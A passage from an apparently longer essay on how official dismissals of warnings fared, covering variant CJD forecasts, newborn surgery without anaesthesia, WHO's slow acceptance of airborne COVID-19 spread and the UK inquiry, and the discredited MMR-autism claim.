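A simplified calculation shows how such ranges arise. Suppose that all the eventual patients were infected in 1989 and that ten had fallen ill by 1996. With the incubation times that Roberts and colleagues later estimated, which average 12 years, about 3.4% of the patients would be ill after seven years, so ten cases would imply a total of about 300. An average of 20 years was also plausible in 1996. With that average and the same relative spread, only about one in 7,500 would be ill after seven years, so ten cases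 would imply a total of about 75,000.

The true figure fell near the bottom of both early ranges. These ranges are the fairest comparison for Lacey's forecasts. Their upper ends were also hundreds of times too high, so a very large number was not absurd in itself. Lacey erred by going well beyond the worst case that the data allowed, and by shifting between hundreds and millions without showing which assumption had changed.

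Later forecasts were also wrong. In *Uncertainty in the Tail of the Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Epidemic*, Garske and Ghani (2010) projected a peak of about 11 cases a year (range 1 to 65) and a median of 390 further cases (range 84 to 3,000), but only a handful have followed. Another forecast was too low. When Roberts and colleagues tested their own model by giving it only the data up to 2006, it predicted about 7 more cases by 2023 in the most susceptible group, but there were 18.

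Critics were right to question Lacey's numbers, but they often treated this as an answer to his main claim. Keeping brain and spinal cord out of food cost little and made sense whether BSE threatened a hundred people or a million. Slaughtering every affected herd would have made sense only if the toll was likely to be very large, and since BSE spread mainly through feed, most of the animals killed would have been healthy. The government could have rejected Lacey's remedy and still told people plainly that beef might be dangerous.

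It is harder to say how much the precautions contributed to the low toll. *Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease: recent developments*, a 2017 review, says that the relatively small epidemic may mean there is a significant barrier to infection between cattle and people, given how much infected material the population ate. The feed and offal bans clearly reduced exposure too. Southwood thought people might never know whether lax enforcement after 1989 had caused any deaths.

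### Silent infections

Some people may still carry the infection without symptoms. Variant CJD leaves abnormal prion protein in the appendix and tonsils, so researchers have tested tissue that surgeons removed for other reasons. The 2014 study *Estimation of the Exposure of the UK Population* summarizes these surveys. Some found no positive samples, while others found rates of about one in 10,000, one in 4,000 and, in a large later survey, one in 2,000. In a population of 67 million, the last two rates would mean roughly 17,000 to 34,000 carriers, compared with 178 known patients.

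That conversion may not be valid. Roberts and colleagues point out that abnormal samples also turned up in appendixes from before 1980, when nobody had yet documented BSE, and in people born after 1996, when strict food controls were in place. Either exposure began earlier and lasted longer than anyone thought, or the test also detects something unrelated to BSE. Silent infection does occur, though. At least two people caught the infection from blood transfusions without falling ill from it, and three others developed variant CJD after transfusions. Nobody in Britain is known to have caught the infection from blood given since 1999, when the health service began filtering white cells out of donations.

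A second wave could come from people with a different genotype. At one position in the prion gene, each person inherits either methionine (M) or valine (V) from each parent. All genotyped patients with a definite diagnosis had two Ms, except for one MV patient who died in 2016. In kuru, a related disease that spread through funeral cannibalism in Papua New Guinea, people with the MV type sometimes took more than 40 years to fall ill.

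Roberts and colleagues, who were advising the government, estimate a 48% chance that Britain will see no further cases and an average of 2.7. A different assumption about very long incubation times raises the average to 6.6, and to 17.9 if doctors also missed four earlier cases. Their deliberately pessimistic scenario gives 65 cases, peaking in the 2030s. It also implies five or six cases between 2024 and 2026, but surveillance had found none by September 2025. The weak point is that cases may be missed, because the MV patient's illness looked more like ordinary CJD than the variant form, and only an examination of the brain can settle the diagnosis. Pathologists examined 70–80% of suspected CJD patients after death two decades ago, but fewer than 10% in recent years.

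## Surgery on newborns without pain relief

Until the mid-1980s, many hospitals operated on newborn babies, especially premature ones, with a drug that paralysed them and little or no anaesthetic. Some doctors believed that babies so young could not feel pain, or would not remember it. Others thought babies probably could feel pain, but feared that anaesthetics would kill them. Doctors could have looked for evidence of harm at any operation, whereas evidence that BSE could harm people took about ten years to appear.

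Much of the story concerns an operation on the ductus arteriosus, a blood vessel that carries blood past the lungs before birth. The vessel normally closes soon after birth, but in premature babies it often stays open, and a surgeon may have to open the chest and tie it off.

Donald Tyler, a paediatric anaesthetist in Seattle, described two light anaesthetic techniques for surgery on newborns (Tyler, 1988, *Pain in the Neonate*). In one, the anaesthetist kept the baby on life support and added a muscle relaxant, which paralyses the body but does not relieve pain. The other, the "Liverpool technique", added nitrous oxide (laughing gas). Nitrous oxide relieves pain well but cannot produce full anaesthesia by itself, and about half of adults given this combination later remember parts of the operation. Tyler thought hospitals had mostly given up paralysis alone by 1988, though some might still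 use it. The Liverpool technique had long been standard for newborns and had a very good short-term safety record.

### How common it was

Figures for how many newborns had surgery without pain relief are rough. *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia*, a review, cites a report from the 1980s that 77% of newborns having ductus surgery received a muscle relaxant alone or with nitrous oxide. That figure combines babies who had no pain relief with babies who had some. Anand and Hickey (1988), in *Pain and Its Effects in the Human Neonate and Fetus*, called minimal or no anaesthesia for newborns "widespread", although textbooks on children's anaesthesia advised against it.

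Practice varied. In 1991 the Los Angeles Times wrote that almost all premature babies had gone without anaesthetic until four or five years earlier. The assistant director of an infant unit in Long Beach replied that this was "totally baseless" and that babies in their care had received adequate pain relief (Los Angeles Times, *Search for Relief From Pain*, 1991).

A survey of specialists suggests that few flatly denied that babies feel pain. *Paediatric anaesthetists' perceptions of neonatal and infant pain* (1988) reports on a questionnaire sent to all 66 members of the association of paediatric anaesthetists in Britain and Ireland, 60 of whom replied. Most believed that even newborns feel pain, but they were reluctant to prescribe painkillers. According to *Neonatal pain perception, management and review of practises among medical workers*, no more than 13%, or about eight of the 60, thought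 that newborns felt nothing. The survey came out after the subject had been in the news for over a year, so some respondents may already have changed their minds.

### Why doctors held back

The fear of anaesthetics was well founded. Halothane, a common anaesthetic gas, depresses the heart more in newborns than in older patients. *Anesthesia and the Developing Brain* lists low blood pressure, irregular heartbeat, lack of oxygen and stopped breathing among the ways a baby could die. Pulse oximeters, which continuously measure oxygen in the blood, became routine only in the late 1980s and early 1990s. But the safety argument had already weakened in 1981, when Robinson and Gregory showed that premature babies having ductus surgery could safely receive fentanyl, a strong opioid that affects the heart much less than halothane does.

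The belief that newborns did not feel pain rested partly on pinprick experiments. In the 1940s the psychologist Myrtle McGraw pricked babies and saw that newborns moved their whole bodies vaguely instead of pulling the limb away. She took this to mean that the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, was not yet involved. Other researchers found that newborns usually did pull the limb away. Tyler also pointed out that newborns have little control over their movements, so a clumsy response may show poor coordination rather than a lack of feeling. McGraw's experiment could not distinguish between the two.

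Doctors also argued that newborns' pain system was not yet working, since many of their nerves have little myelin, the fatty sheath that speeds up nerve signals. Anand and Hickey answered that adults also feel pain through nerve fibres with little or no myelin. Thin sheaths only slow the signal, which has less distance to travel in a small body.

Some doctors argued that pain matters little if the baby will not remember it. That argument would also excuse hurting an adult who later forgot the pain. The pain also had effects that lasted beyond the procedure. In one randomised trial that Anand and Hickey cite, 90% of circumcised newborns behaved differently for more than 22 hours, compared with 16% of those not circumcised. In a similar trial, babies who had a local anaesthetic did not show these changes.

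The argument that anaesthesia was unsafe for newborns and the argument that they felt little pain supported each other. A doctor who thinks a baby's pain matters little will refuse an anaesthetic that carries even a small risk. It is therefore hard to say which reason drove the practice, and the sources disagree. *Fetal Pain*, a recent review, says clinicians cited the danger of opiates, not evidence that babies were insensitive to pain. Ronald Poland, who chaired the newborn committee of the American Academy of Pediatrics, said many doctors withheld anaesthesia because they thought the part of the brain that responds to pain was less developed in babies (Los Angeles Times, *Painkillers Recommended for Surgery on Premature Babies*).

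Before the 1980s, nobody had run a randomised trial to see whether babies recovered as well under light anaesthesia as under full anaesthesia. Cumbria's scientists had likewise assumed, without measuring, that peat would behave like clay. The babies could not report what had happened to them. The muscle relaxant also paralysed them, so they could not cry, grimace or pull away, any of which might have alerted the staff.

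### Jill Lawson

Jeffrey Lawson, who weighed 1 pound 11 ounces (about 765 grams), had ductus surgery in 1985. The American Veterinary Medical Association's *Evolution of pain management in children holds parallels for animals* (2001) says that a neonatologist had assured his mother, Jill, that he would have an anaesthetic. When she read his medical records, she found that he had received only pancuronium, a muscle relaxant. He died about a month after the operation, but he was extremely ill, so his death does not show what the lack of anaesthetic did to him.

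Lawson described the operation in a 1986 letter to the journal Birth. She had questioned the anaesthetist, who replied that Jeffrey was too sick for powerful anaesthetics, and that nobody had ever demonstrated to her that premature babies feel pain. The first reason was a medical judgement that might have been right for this baby. The second required proof of pain, which anaesthetists did not ask for before anaesthetising adults.

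The Washington Post reported the story in August 1986 (the AVMA article says 1987). There was a public outcry, and other parents came forward. Lawson was an outsider with no medical standing and no measurements of her own, but she had an accurate record of what the hospital had done. Her account informed parents, most of whom had no idea that surgeons might operate on their child without pain relief.

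### The trials

By then Kanwaljeet Anand, a young Indian doctor at Oxford, had spent several years measuring how newborns respond to surgery. An injured body releases adrenaline and other stress hormones, which raise blood sugar and break down tissue for energy. Anand found that this response was several times larger in newborns than in adults, though it didn't last as long.

*Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery* (Anand, Sippell and Aynsley-Green, 1987) tested whether better pain relief would reduce the stress response to surgery. All 16 premature babies in the trial had ductus surgery under nitrous oxide and a muscle relaxant, much like the Liverpool technique. Eight of them, chosen at random, also received fentanyl, at 10 micrograms per kilogram of body weight.

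The babies without fentanyl had significantly larger changes in adrenaline, noradrenaline and several other hormones, and in blood sugar and lactate. On the second and third days after surgery, their urine contained more of a chemical that muscles release as they break down. They also had more circulatory and metabolic complications and needed more ventilator support.

The only planned difference between the groups was the fentanyl, so the trial is good evidence that ordinary light anaesthesia left much of the stress of surgery untreated. It is weaker evidence about complications, because one or two babies could change the result in groups of eight. None of the babies was given only a paralysing drug, so the trial gives no direct evidence about that practice. Anand's team then ran a trial with 36 newborns having other kinds of surgery and found that adding halothane also reduced the hormone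 response.

The first trial caused a scandal, and much of the anger was directed at the researchers. Some letter writers to the Lancet objected that they had used an inadequate technique, and a British parliamentary investigation examined the allegation that they had experimented on helpless infants. The researchers replied that the technique was well accepted and that they had been testing an improvement to it. Washington University School of Medicine's *Kanwaljeet S. Anand Oral History* (2019) records that colleagues were at first unenthusiastic about Anand's work, and that newspapers attacked the doctors and later printed apologies.

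The reversal came in September 1987, when the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended general anaesthesia wherever possible for operations on babies and said that even premature ones could feel deep pain during surgery. Anand and Hickey's review appeared in the New England Journal of Medicine two months later, with an editorial that called the idea of insensitive newborns "now outmoded" (Los Angeles Times, 1987). Anand and Hickey were more careful, writing that none of their data could show whether a newborn experiences pain as an older child does. The case for anaesthesia rested instead on the stress response, better recovery and humane considerations.

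Between 1987 and 1990 Anand and Hickey tested deeper anaesthesia on 45 newborns having heart surgery. Thirty received high doses of sufentanil, an opioid related to fentanyl, and fifteen received halothane and morphine. Four babies died after the operation, all of them in the halothane and morphine group. If the two treatments had been equally safe, all four deaths would have fallen in that smaller group by chance only about once in 109 trials. But halothane weakens a newborn's heart, so some of the difference may have come from that drug rather than the stress of pain. In its story on the results, the Associated Press reported that many doctors still anaesthetised babies only lightly, out of "lingering fears of harm" (Roanoke Times, 1992).

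### What the campaign added

Lawson's campaign did not start the research. Anand had published on the hormonal effects of ductus surgery in 1985, and his trial came out five months after the Washington Post story, too soon to be a response to it. Others were working on the problem too. *Personal perspectives*, a memoir by psychologist Ruth Grunau, describes work in the 1980s on the nerves of newborn animals and on babies' facial expressions. Intensive care nurses in Montreal asked Celeste Johnston in the early 1980s for a way to measure infants' pain, and in 1986 she published evidence that painful procedures changed their heart rates and oxygen levels (National Geographic, *Why it's so hard to treat pain in infants*). The nurses had evidently suspected that their patients were in pain well before the official position changed.

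But research had not been enough to change practice. Six years passed between the first demonstration that fentanyl was safe for these babies and the academy's statement. Tyler wrote in 1988 that concern in the United States arose from information unrelated to Anand's study. He does not say what it was, but it was probably the publicity about Jeffrey Lawson. Andersen (2020), in *To know where we came from*, considers personal stories like Lawson's as important as the research in bringing about change.

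The campaign probably made the academy act sooner, and the research gave it a safe method to recommend. Without fentanyl, an anaesthetist could still have told an angry parent that giving pain relief was worse than withholding it. Better monitors and more specialists in children's anaesthesia also helped, and neither had much to do with the campaign or the research. With so much evidence accumulating, the change would probably have come without Lawson, but more babies would have had surgery without pain relief before it did.

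### Pain in newborns today

Researchers can now record a baby's brain activity during a heel prick. Very premature babies show large bursts of activity that a tap can also produce. A few weeks before the normal time of birth, babies are more likely to show a distinct brainwave for pain, similar to an adult's. One of the researchers warns in Scientific American's *The Mystery of How Babies Experience Pain* that these recordings do not show what a baby feels, because nobody can measure the emotional side of a newborn's pain.

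Early pain may also have lasting effects. Toronto researchers found in the 1990s that boys circumcised as newborns reacted more strongly to vaccination months later than uncircumcised boys did. The 2017 paper *Improving the treatment of infant pain* links early pain to changes in the brain's white matter and in later thinking skills. This link is harder to interpret because the babies who go through the most painful procedures are usually also the sickest.

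Babies now routinely have anaesthesia for major surgery, but they often get no pain relief for smaller procedures. *A blinded randomised placebo-controlled trial investigating the efficacy of morphine analgesia*, a trial protocol, says that a baby in intensive care goes through about ten painful procedures a day and gets specific pain relief for less than a quarter of them, even counting comforts such as skin-to-skin contact with the mother. Doubts about whether newborns feel pain also persist in some places. In a 2023 survey of 336 staff in eastern Ethiopia, about one in seven disagreed, at least partly, that full-term newborns feel pain, and another 13% did not know (*Neonatal pain management practices in Somali region of Ethiopia*).

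The old worry about drugs also remains. The morphine trial stopped after 31 babies because those on morphine had more breathing problems and showed no sign of feeling less pain. The Newborn Critical Care Center's *Procedural Pain Guidelines* (2025) tell staff to limit the cumulative effects of untreated pain on the developing brain and to consider that opioids may also affect it. They also aim to reduce the number of painful procedures, which lowers both risks.

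## Airborne spread of COVID-19

In early 2020, health authorities had to tell people how to avoid COVID-19 before anyone had closely studied how it spread. They believed the virus travelled by touch and in large droplets, so they advised people to wash their hands, clean surfaces and keep a metre or two apart. Some scientists warned that people were also catching it by breathing it in. Many of these scientists were physicists, chemists and engineers who studied particles in the air, and they had little standing in infection control, which aims to stop diseases spreading in hospitals. The World Health Organization (WHO) publicly rejected the warning in March 2020 and did not explicitly accept it until the end of 2021.

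### Droplets and aerosols

Everyone breathes out wet particles of many sizes, and more when talking, singing or coughing. In the droplet model, the large particles cause infection. They either hit someone's eyes, nose or mouth or drop to the ground within a metre or two. If this model is right, standing back, washing hands and wearing a loose surgical mask should be enough protection.

In the aerosol model, people inhale particles small enough to float. Like cigarette smoke, these are densest close to their source, but they also drift through a room and build up if the air is stale. Someone on the far side of the room can breathe in enough virus over two hours to fall ill. Keeping a distance therefore helps less in this model, while fresh or filtered air helps a lot. So does a *respirator*, a mask that seals to the face and filters out fine particles. British hospitals use FFP3 respirators,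 and American hospitals use a similar type called N95.

A small particle's falling speed in still air rises roughly with the square of its diameter. A particle 100 microns across (a tenth of a millimetre) falls from head height to the floor in about five seconds. A 10-micron particle takes about eight minutes, and a 5-micron particle takes about half an hour.

In July 2020 WHO still put the boundary between droplets and aerosols at 5 microns. This made a 10-micron particle a droplet, which should land within a metre or two, although it can stay in the air for eight minutes and could easily cross a room in that time. In *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022) put the true boundary at 60 to 100 microns, depending on conditions. A 100-micron particle has 8,000 times the mass of a 5-micron one, so the error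 was large, and it wrongly classed most of the particle sizes that people can inhale as droplets.

### How infection control came to distrust the air

Jimenez and colleagues trace the mistake back more than a century. Several of them had campaigned for recognition of airborne spread, so their history is one side's account of the dispute. They also repeat the legend that Vienna ignored and ridiculed Semmelweis. But the main steps of their argument rest on published experiments that readers can check.

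For about two thousand years doctors blamed bad air, or *miasma*, for most epidemics. In the nineteenth century researchers found that cholera spreads through water, childbed fever on hands and malaria through mosquitoes. Anyone who called a disease airborne in 1900 was repeating a theory that had recently been proved wrong for several diseases.

Charles Chapin, the health officer of Providence, Rhode Island, argued in his 1910 book *The Sources and Modes of Infection* that most infections pass by contact, which for him included both touch and spray from a nearby person's mouth. He knew of evidence that germs could travel further. In 1905 the microbiologist M. H. Gordon had gargled with an easily recognised bacterium and recited Shakespeare in an empty House of Commons, and colonies grew on plates more than 21 metres away. Chapin reasoned that germs begin to die outside the body, so most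 infection must happen at close range. He also had a practical motive, because he had found that people would not take care over contact while they thought the air carried disease, and he wanted them "freed from the specter of infected air".

Chapin treated infection at close range as a sign of droplets. But aerosols are also densest at close range, so both theories predict more infection there, and evidence that is equally likely under both cannot favour either. Alexander Langmuir, who led epidemiology at what is now the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from 1949 to 1969, made the same error in a study of military barracks. Illness fell when the army reduced crowding, and he and his collaborators took this as support for droplets.

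William Wells, an engineer at Harvard, had published roughly the right size boundary between droplets that fall and those that float in 1934. He and his wife Mildred, a physician, put ultraviolet lamps near the ceilings of schools, where they could kill germs only in air that rose to them, and cases of measles and chickenpox fell sharply. Later trials had mixed results, probably because the children in them also shared air elsewhere, such as on school buses. Critics accused the couple of reviving the miasma theory, which blamed disease on bad air.

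In 1962 Wells and his colleagues showed that tuberculosis spreads through the air. For two years they piped air from a tuberculosis ward to 150 guinea pigs, and about three animals a month caught the disease. None did in a control group whose air first passed under ultraviolet light. The 5-micron cutoff seems to date from this period. Only particles smaller than about 5 microns reach the deepest part of the lung, where tuberculosis takes hold, and later writers apparently confused that limit with the size above which particles quickly fall to the ground.

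Specialists did not accept that measles and chickenpox were airborne until the 1980s, after outbreaks in which people caught them without sharing a room with a patient. They had not asked for similar proof of droplet spread. Jimenez and colleagues cite a literature review, published around the start of the pandemic, that found no direct evidence that large droplets were the route of transmission for any disease.

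### The warnings of 2020

On 28 March 2020 WHO said on Twitter that COVID-19 was "NOT AIRBORNE" and labelled the contrary claim misinformation. It made an exception for a few hospital procedures, such as putting a tube down a patient's windpipe, which specialists thought produced large amounts of aerosol. This dismissal was firmer than the first official statements about Cumbrian lambs or British beef, which included a promise to keep checking.

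There was little evidence either way at that point. Early announcements in China had called the virus airborne, and the related virus that caused SARS in 2003 had spread through a Hong Kong housing estate, apparently via an air shaft. WHO had no good grounds for certainty and could reasonably have said that it did not know whether the virus was airborne.

In July 2020 Lidia Morawska, who studies air quality in Brisbane, and Donald Milton, an American environmental health specialist, published an appeal backed by 239 scientists. They asked health authorities to recognise airborne spread and to recommend better ventilation, air filtration and less crowding indoors. They acknowledged that not everyone accepted the evidence but argued that it was strong enough to justify precautions. WHO conceded in a scientific brief that month that airborne spread was possible but still treated it as unlikely.

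Health workers were also asking for protection. In March 2020 the Hazards Campaign, a British network of trade unions and safety groups, wrote to the workplace safety regulator, urging it to enforce the law strictly. In August several professional bodies formed an alliance, later called the COVID-19 Airborne Transmission Alliance (CATA). CATA (2025) told a public inquiry that its members had come together because of what they had seen on the front line. At its height the alliance represented about 100,000 health workers. In June 2021 it met the government with a delegation that included the main doctors' and nurses' unions and represented more than a million health workers.

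The aerosol scientists could explain how particles move through a ward. Health workers could report that colleagues in surgical masks were falling ill, but they could seldom tell whether a colleague had caught the virus from a patient, in the canteen or at home.

### Why infection-control specialists held out

In early 2020 each person with COVID-19 infected two or three others on average, compared with 12 to 18 for measles. WHO's advisers suggested that an airborne disease would spread faster. Jimenez and colleagues reply that tuberculosis of the lungs spreads only through the air and is less contagious than COVID-19. The number of people each patient infects also varies widely. If nine infected people each infect one other person and the tenth infects 16 at a party, the average is 2.5. People differ widely in how much virus they breathe out, which would also explain why many people who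 shared a room with a patient stayed well.

Evidence about masks gave the experts who dismissed the warning a better argument. Respirators block far more fine particles than surgical masks do in laboratory tests, but the difference is hard to find in hospitals. Mark Loeb of McMaster University in Canada led a trial, published in 2022, that randomly assigned about 1,000 health workers in four countries to wear surgical masks or N95 respirators while caring for COVID-19 patients. About 10.5% of those in surgical masks caught the disease, against 9.3% of those in N95s. Allowing for chance, the result was compatible with surgical masks leaving staff with anything from somewhat less risk than N95s to about 70% more.

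A trial like this tests a mask policy as well as the mask's filter. Staff take their masks off to eat, and they catch the virus from colleagues and family, so even an excellent respirator might show only a small benefit. The result is therefore weak evidence about how the virus travels.

Susan Hopkins, chief medical adviser at the UK Health Security Agency, told the inquiry in 2024 that the evidence for respirators was weak and that wearing them caused real harm. She said staff had developed facial ulcers and had trouble breathing and staying hydrated (BBC News' *High-grade masks evidence weak, Covid inquiry told*). BBC News noted that other research appeared to show a substantial benefit on hospital wards.

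Supply was also a factor. Britain had planned for pandemic flu, and in early March 2020 its stockpiles held about 68 million surgical masks and 2.6 million respirators. Each respirator wearer also needed a fit test to check the seal. Jimenez and colleagues suspect that health organisations avoided the word "airborne" partly because of what hospitals would then have to buy and the legal and labour disputes that might follow.

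Shortages and facial ulcers are reasons to ration respirators, but they are not evidence about how a virus spreads. A government without enough respirators could still have told people that the virus might be airborne, kept respirators for the most dangerous work, and asked everyone else to open windows and meet outdoors. Lacey's critics had similarly confused separate questions about BSE.

The droplet advice also partly worked, because keeping people apart reduces the dose of aerosol, and this made its error harder to notice. But officials who thought in terms of droplets also spent billions of dollars worldwide on plexiglass screens for schools. Screens stop droplets but do little against floating particles, and may make infection more likely by disrupting airflow.

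### The evidence that changed minds

A choir rehearsal in Skagit County, Washington, in March 2020 became one of the best-known examples of *superspreading*, in which one person infects many others. Sixty-one people, one of whom had symptoms, rehearsed for two and a half hours, and 52 of the other 60 became confirmed or probable cases. Aerosols are a natural explanation for so many infections across a hall, but the singers had also sat close together and shared snacks, and the county's investigators emphasised close contact. If people move around enough, either aerosols or close contact could explain a single outbreak like this.

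Cases in quarantine hotels were harder to attribute to droplets that fall within two metres. Guests caught the virus from people staying in other rooms, and investigators could rule out most of the usual contact. Hospitals also reported that staff caught the virus despite surgical masks and eye protection, and that patients caught it from others in the same room despite distance and barriers between beds. Similar evidence had persuaded specialists that measles and chickenpox are airborne.

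Air samples were the most direct evidence of airborne spread and the hardest to get, because sampling machines tend to damage the virus. In 2020 a team at the University of Florida grew live virus from hospital air collected 2 to 4.8 metres from patients. WHO had by then commissioned a review of airborne spread from a group that included no aerosol scientists and considered only whether anyone had found live virus in the air. Jimenez and colleagues object that nobody had done this for tuberculosis, measles or chickenpox, which are accepted as airborne. Failure to find live virus is weak evidence against airborne spread if the method usually fails.

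Several teams also found that breathing, talking and coughing released more aerosol than many of the hospital procedures listed as aerosol-generating. A nurse without a respirator beside a coughing patient could therefore be at greater risk than a colleague who wore one for a procedure.

### How the official position changed

WHO and the CDC moved in small steps, which Jimenez and colleagues traced up to early 2022.

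| Date | Organisation | Position |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | WHO | Not airborne, except during certain medical procedures |
| July 2020 | WHO | Airborne spread possible but unlikely |
| September 2020 | CDC | Accepts airborne spread on its website, then removes the text three days later |
| November 2020 | WHO | Promotes ventilation without explaining why |
| April 2021 | WHO | Aerosols are important; avoids the word "airborne" |
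| May 2021 | CDC | Inhaling aerosols is important |
| December 2021 | WHO | One web page says the virus is airborne at short and long range |

Neither organisation publicised the changes much. Around the time of the April 2021 change in wording, a senior WHO official told a journalist that "the reason we're promoting ventilation is that this virus can be airborne", but added that WHO was avoiding the word. An adviser to one national government admitted privately that officials needed a way to save face.

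In April 2024 WHO published new terminology after consulting public health agencies in Africa, China, Europe and the United States. It dropped the distinction between droplets and aerosols and now calls them all "infectious respiratory particles", whatever their size. "Airborne" now covers particles that people inhale at any distance. WHO added that hospitals need not take the full set of precautions they use for measles or tuberculosis whenever a disease is called airborne, which removes one of the old reasons for avoiding the word.

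In Britain, the Infection Prevention and Control (IPC) Cell, whose members came from the health service and government bodies, wrote the guidance on masks. The inquiry published minutes of the group's meeting on 22 December 2020, just after the more contagious Alpha variant appeared. At the meeting, Colin Brown of Public Health England, the government's health agency, said that understanding of aerosol spread had changed and advised moving to FFP3 respirators as a precaution while waiting for evidence. The group decided against it. The guidance did not say that respirators should be available to "all relevant staff", depending on a risk assessment, until January 2022.

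The nurses' union, the RCN, had complained that the September 2021 draft of the guidance did not acknowledge that airborne spread was likely outside the listed procedures. On 23 March 2022, Welsh government advisers warned in the Technical Advisory Cell's *Effectiveness of PPE against SARS-Cov-2* (2022) that new English guidance due the following week would again treat COVID-19 as a droplet disease and "may not be fit for purpose". By then the campaigners had allies inside government but still could not get the guidance rewritten.

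### What the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the former judge Baroness Hallett, published its Module 3 report, on the health service, on 19 March 2026. The *Module 3 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* calls the initial guidance "flawed" because it assumed that the virus spread by contact and did not properly consider how far it also spread through the air. Hallett's statement on the report goes further, describing "fundamental flaws" that put patients and health workers at risk.

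The main remedy proposed in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on healthcare systems in the 4 nations* is that guidance in a future pandemic should allow for every plausible route of infection until there is enough evidence to rule it out. The group that writes the guidance should include experts in how viruses spread as well as clinicians, and should explain the reasons for its advice. The report also asks governments and employers to train more people to fit-test respirators.

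A rule like this would have prevented the message of March 2020, since airborne spread was plausible and nobody had ruled it out. It would not have produced more respirators. People could also still disagree about which routes are plausible and how much evidence is enough. Chapin, for example, would have argued in 1910 that he had enough. The requirement to publish reasons may be more useful, because outsiders could then have directly challenged the 5-micron cutoff and the argument from measles.

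The government published its response to the ten recommendations in September 2026 (Department of Health and Social Care, *UK government response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 3 report*, 2026).

### What campaigners still dispute

The campaigners welcomed the findings about airborne spread but objected to much of the rest. In June, Greater Manchester Hazards Centre's *The Inquiry Must Convert COVID-19 IPC Findings into Law* (2026) demanded legal standards for ventilation in health and care buildings, and a legal duty on employers to provide respirators to staff who treat patients with infectious respiratory disease. CATA's leaders complained that the Inquiry had said too little about employers' legal duties and had held nobody to account (BOHS's *COVID-19 Inquiry Report Leaves UK Unprepared for Future Airborne Threats, Experts Warn*). They also said that lawyers for injured staff suspected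 government lawyers of influencing the passage on respirators, but they gave no evidence of such influence.

The main unresolved question is whether health workers should wear FFP3 respirators instead of surgical masks. The Inquiry found no conclusive evidence to support adopting FFP3s, which disappointed the doctors' union, the British Medical Association. The union pointed to studies in which FFP3s gave much better protection than surgical masks (Tonkin, 2026, *‘Almost superhuman’ staff saved NHS from Covid disaster, inquiry finds*). CATA adds that the NHS already uses FFP3s against other airborne diseases, and that no one at the hearings produced credible evidence that surgical masks are as good.

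The Inquiry wants officials to assume that a virus may be airborne until evidence shows otherwise, but does not want them to assume that respirators, which are designed for airborne particles, work better than other masks on a ward. One reason to treat the two assumptions differently is that respirators have costs and side effects that a statement in a guidance document does not. That reason is weaker for a nurse leaning over a coughing patient than for one at a desk, and a trial that pools the two groups would tend to hide any benefit at the bedside.

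The share of COVID-19 infections caught through the air is less settled than either side suggests. Jimenez and colleagues think air is the main route. CATA (2026) told its members that the Inquiry had confirmed this, but the Inquiry's summary says only that the virus "also" spread through the air. The exact share hardly matters for most precautions, since opening a window is worthwhile whether aerosols cause a third of infections or nearly all of them. It matters more when a hospital has to decide how much to spend on ventilation and respirators.

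## Two dismissals that held: the MMR vaccine and the Large Hadron Collider

In February 1998 the Lancet published a paper on 12 children seen at the Royal Free Hospital in London. All had bowel symptoms, and the paper said they had lost speech or other skills after developing normally. For eight of them, parents or doctors had linked the change to the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, which British children get soon after their first birthday. The lead author, Andrew Wakefield, was an academic gastroenterologist, so both vaccine safety and autism lay outside his field. The paper said it had not proved a link, but at a press conference Wakefield recommended giving the three vaccines separately until the question was settled.

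Health officials rejected the claim, and experts convened by the Medical Research Council reported within weeks that they found no evidence for it. Many parents believed Wakefield anyway. In England, the share of two-year-olds who had received the vaccine fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04. Measles stops spreading only when about 95% of people are immune, and outbreaks followed.

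### Why parents found the claim credible

Parents often first notice signs of autism in a child's second year, just after several vaccinations. The psychologist Helen Tager-Flusberg told KFF Health News that the signs tend to appear at that age anyway, but that parents feel they have lost a perfect child and look for an outside cause.

A rough calculation shows how often parents would notice the first signs of autism soon after the vaccine by chance. Suppose that 500,000 children a year get the vaccine, that one in 200 is autistic, and that half of those children's parents first notice signs during the following year. That makes 1,250 families. If the first signs are spread evenly over the year, about 100 families will notice them within a month of the injection, even if the vaccine has no effect at all. Those families will accurately remember a healthy child who had an injection and then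 changed.

The paper's findings could not distinguish this coincidence from a real effect, because it covered only twelve children at one hospital and had no comparison group. Families who already suspected the vaccine also had a reason to seek out a doctor who was investigating it. The economists Geddes wrote about had the same problem when they looked only at countries that had grown fast.

British parents also had reason to distrust official assurances, since the government had abandoned its claims about the safety of beef only two years earlier.

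### The retraction

In 2004 the journalist Brian Deer reported in the Sunday Times that Wakefield had received money through a lawyer who was preparing a case against the vaccine's makers, and that some of the 12 children were involved in that case. Ten of Wakefield's twelve co-authors then withdrew the suggestion of a link. In January 2010 a panel of the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, found that Wakefield had acted dishonestly. The Lancet retracted the paper days later, and the council struck him off the medical register that May. In 2011 Deer reported in the BMJ that the paper had described all 12 children as previously normal, although the medical records of five showed earlier concerns about their development.

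A retraction removes the evidence for a claim but doesn't show that the claim is false, and a dishonest researcher can be right by luck. The case against Wakefield's claim rests on other people's studies, the first of which appeared years before the lawyer's money became public.

### Testing the claim

If the vaccine caused a noticeable share of autism, diagnoses should have jumped after Britain introduced it in 1988. In 1999 a study of 498 autistic children in north London found that diagnoses were already rising before then and did not change suddenly afterward. Japan allowed the reverse test when it stopped using the combined vaccine in 1993. Researchers in Yokohama found that diagnoses kept rising among children born after the vaccine was withdrawn.

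The largest single test came from Denmark, where national registers record every child's vaccinations and diagnoses, so the result did not depend on what parents remembered. For *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (2019), Hviid, Hansen and colleagues followed 657,461 children born from 1999 to 2010, from age one until August 2013. Doctors diagnosed 6,517 of them with autism.

The study's main result is a hazard ratio, the rate of new diagnoses among vaccinated children divided by the rate among unvaccinated children of the same age. A ratio of 1 means no difference. After adjustment for other risk factors, the ratio was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.02, so the data fit anything from a 15% lower rate among vaccinated children to a 2% higher one. Even at the upper end, the vaccine would account for no more than about 130 of the 6,517 diagnoses.

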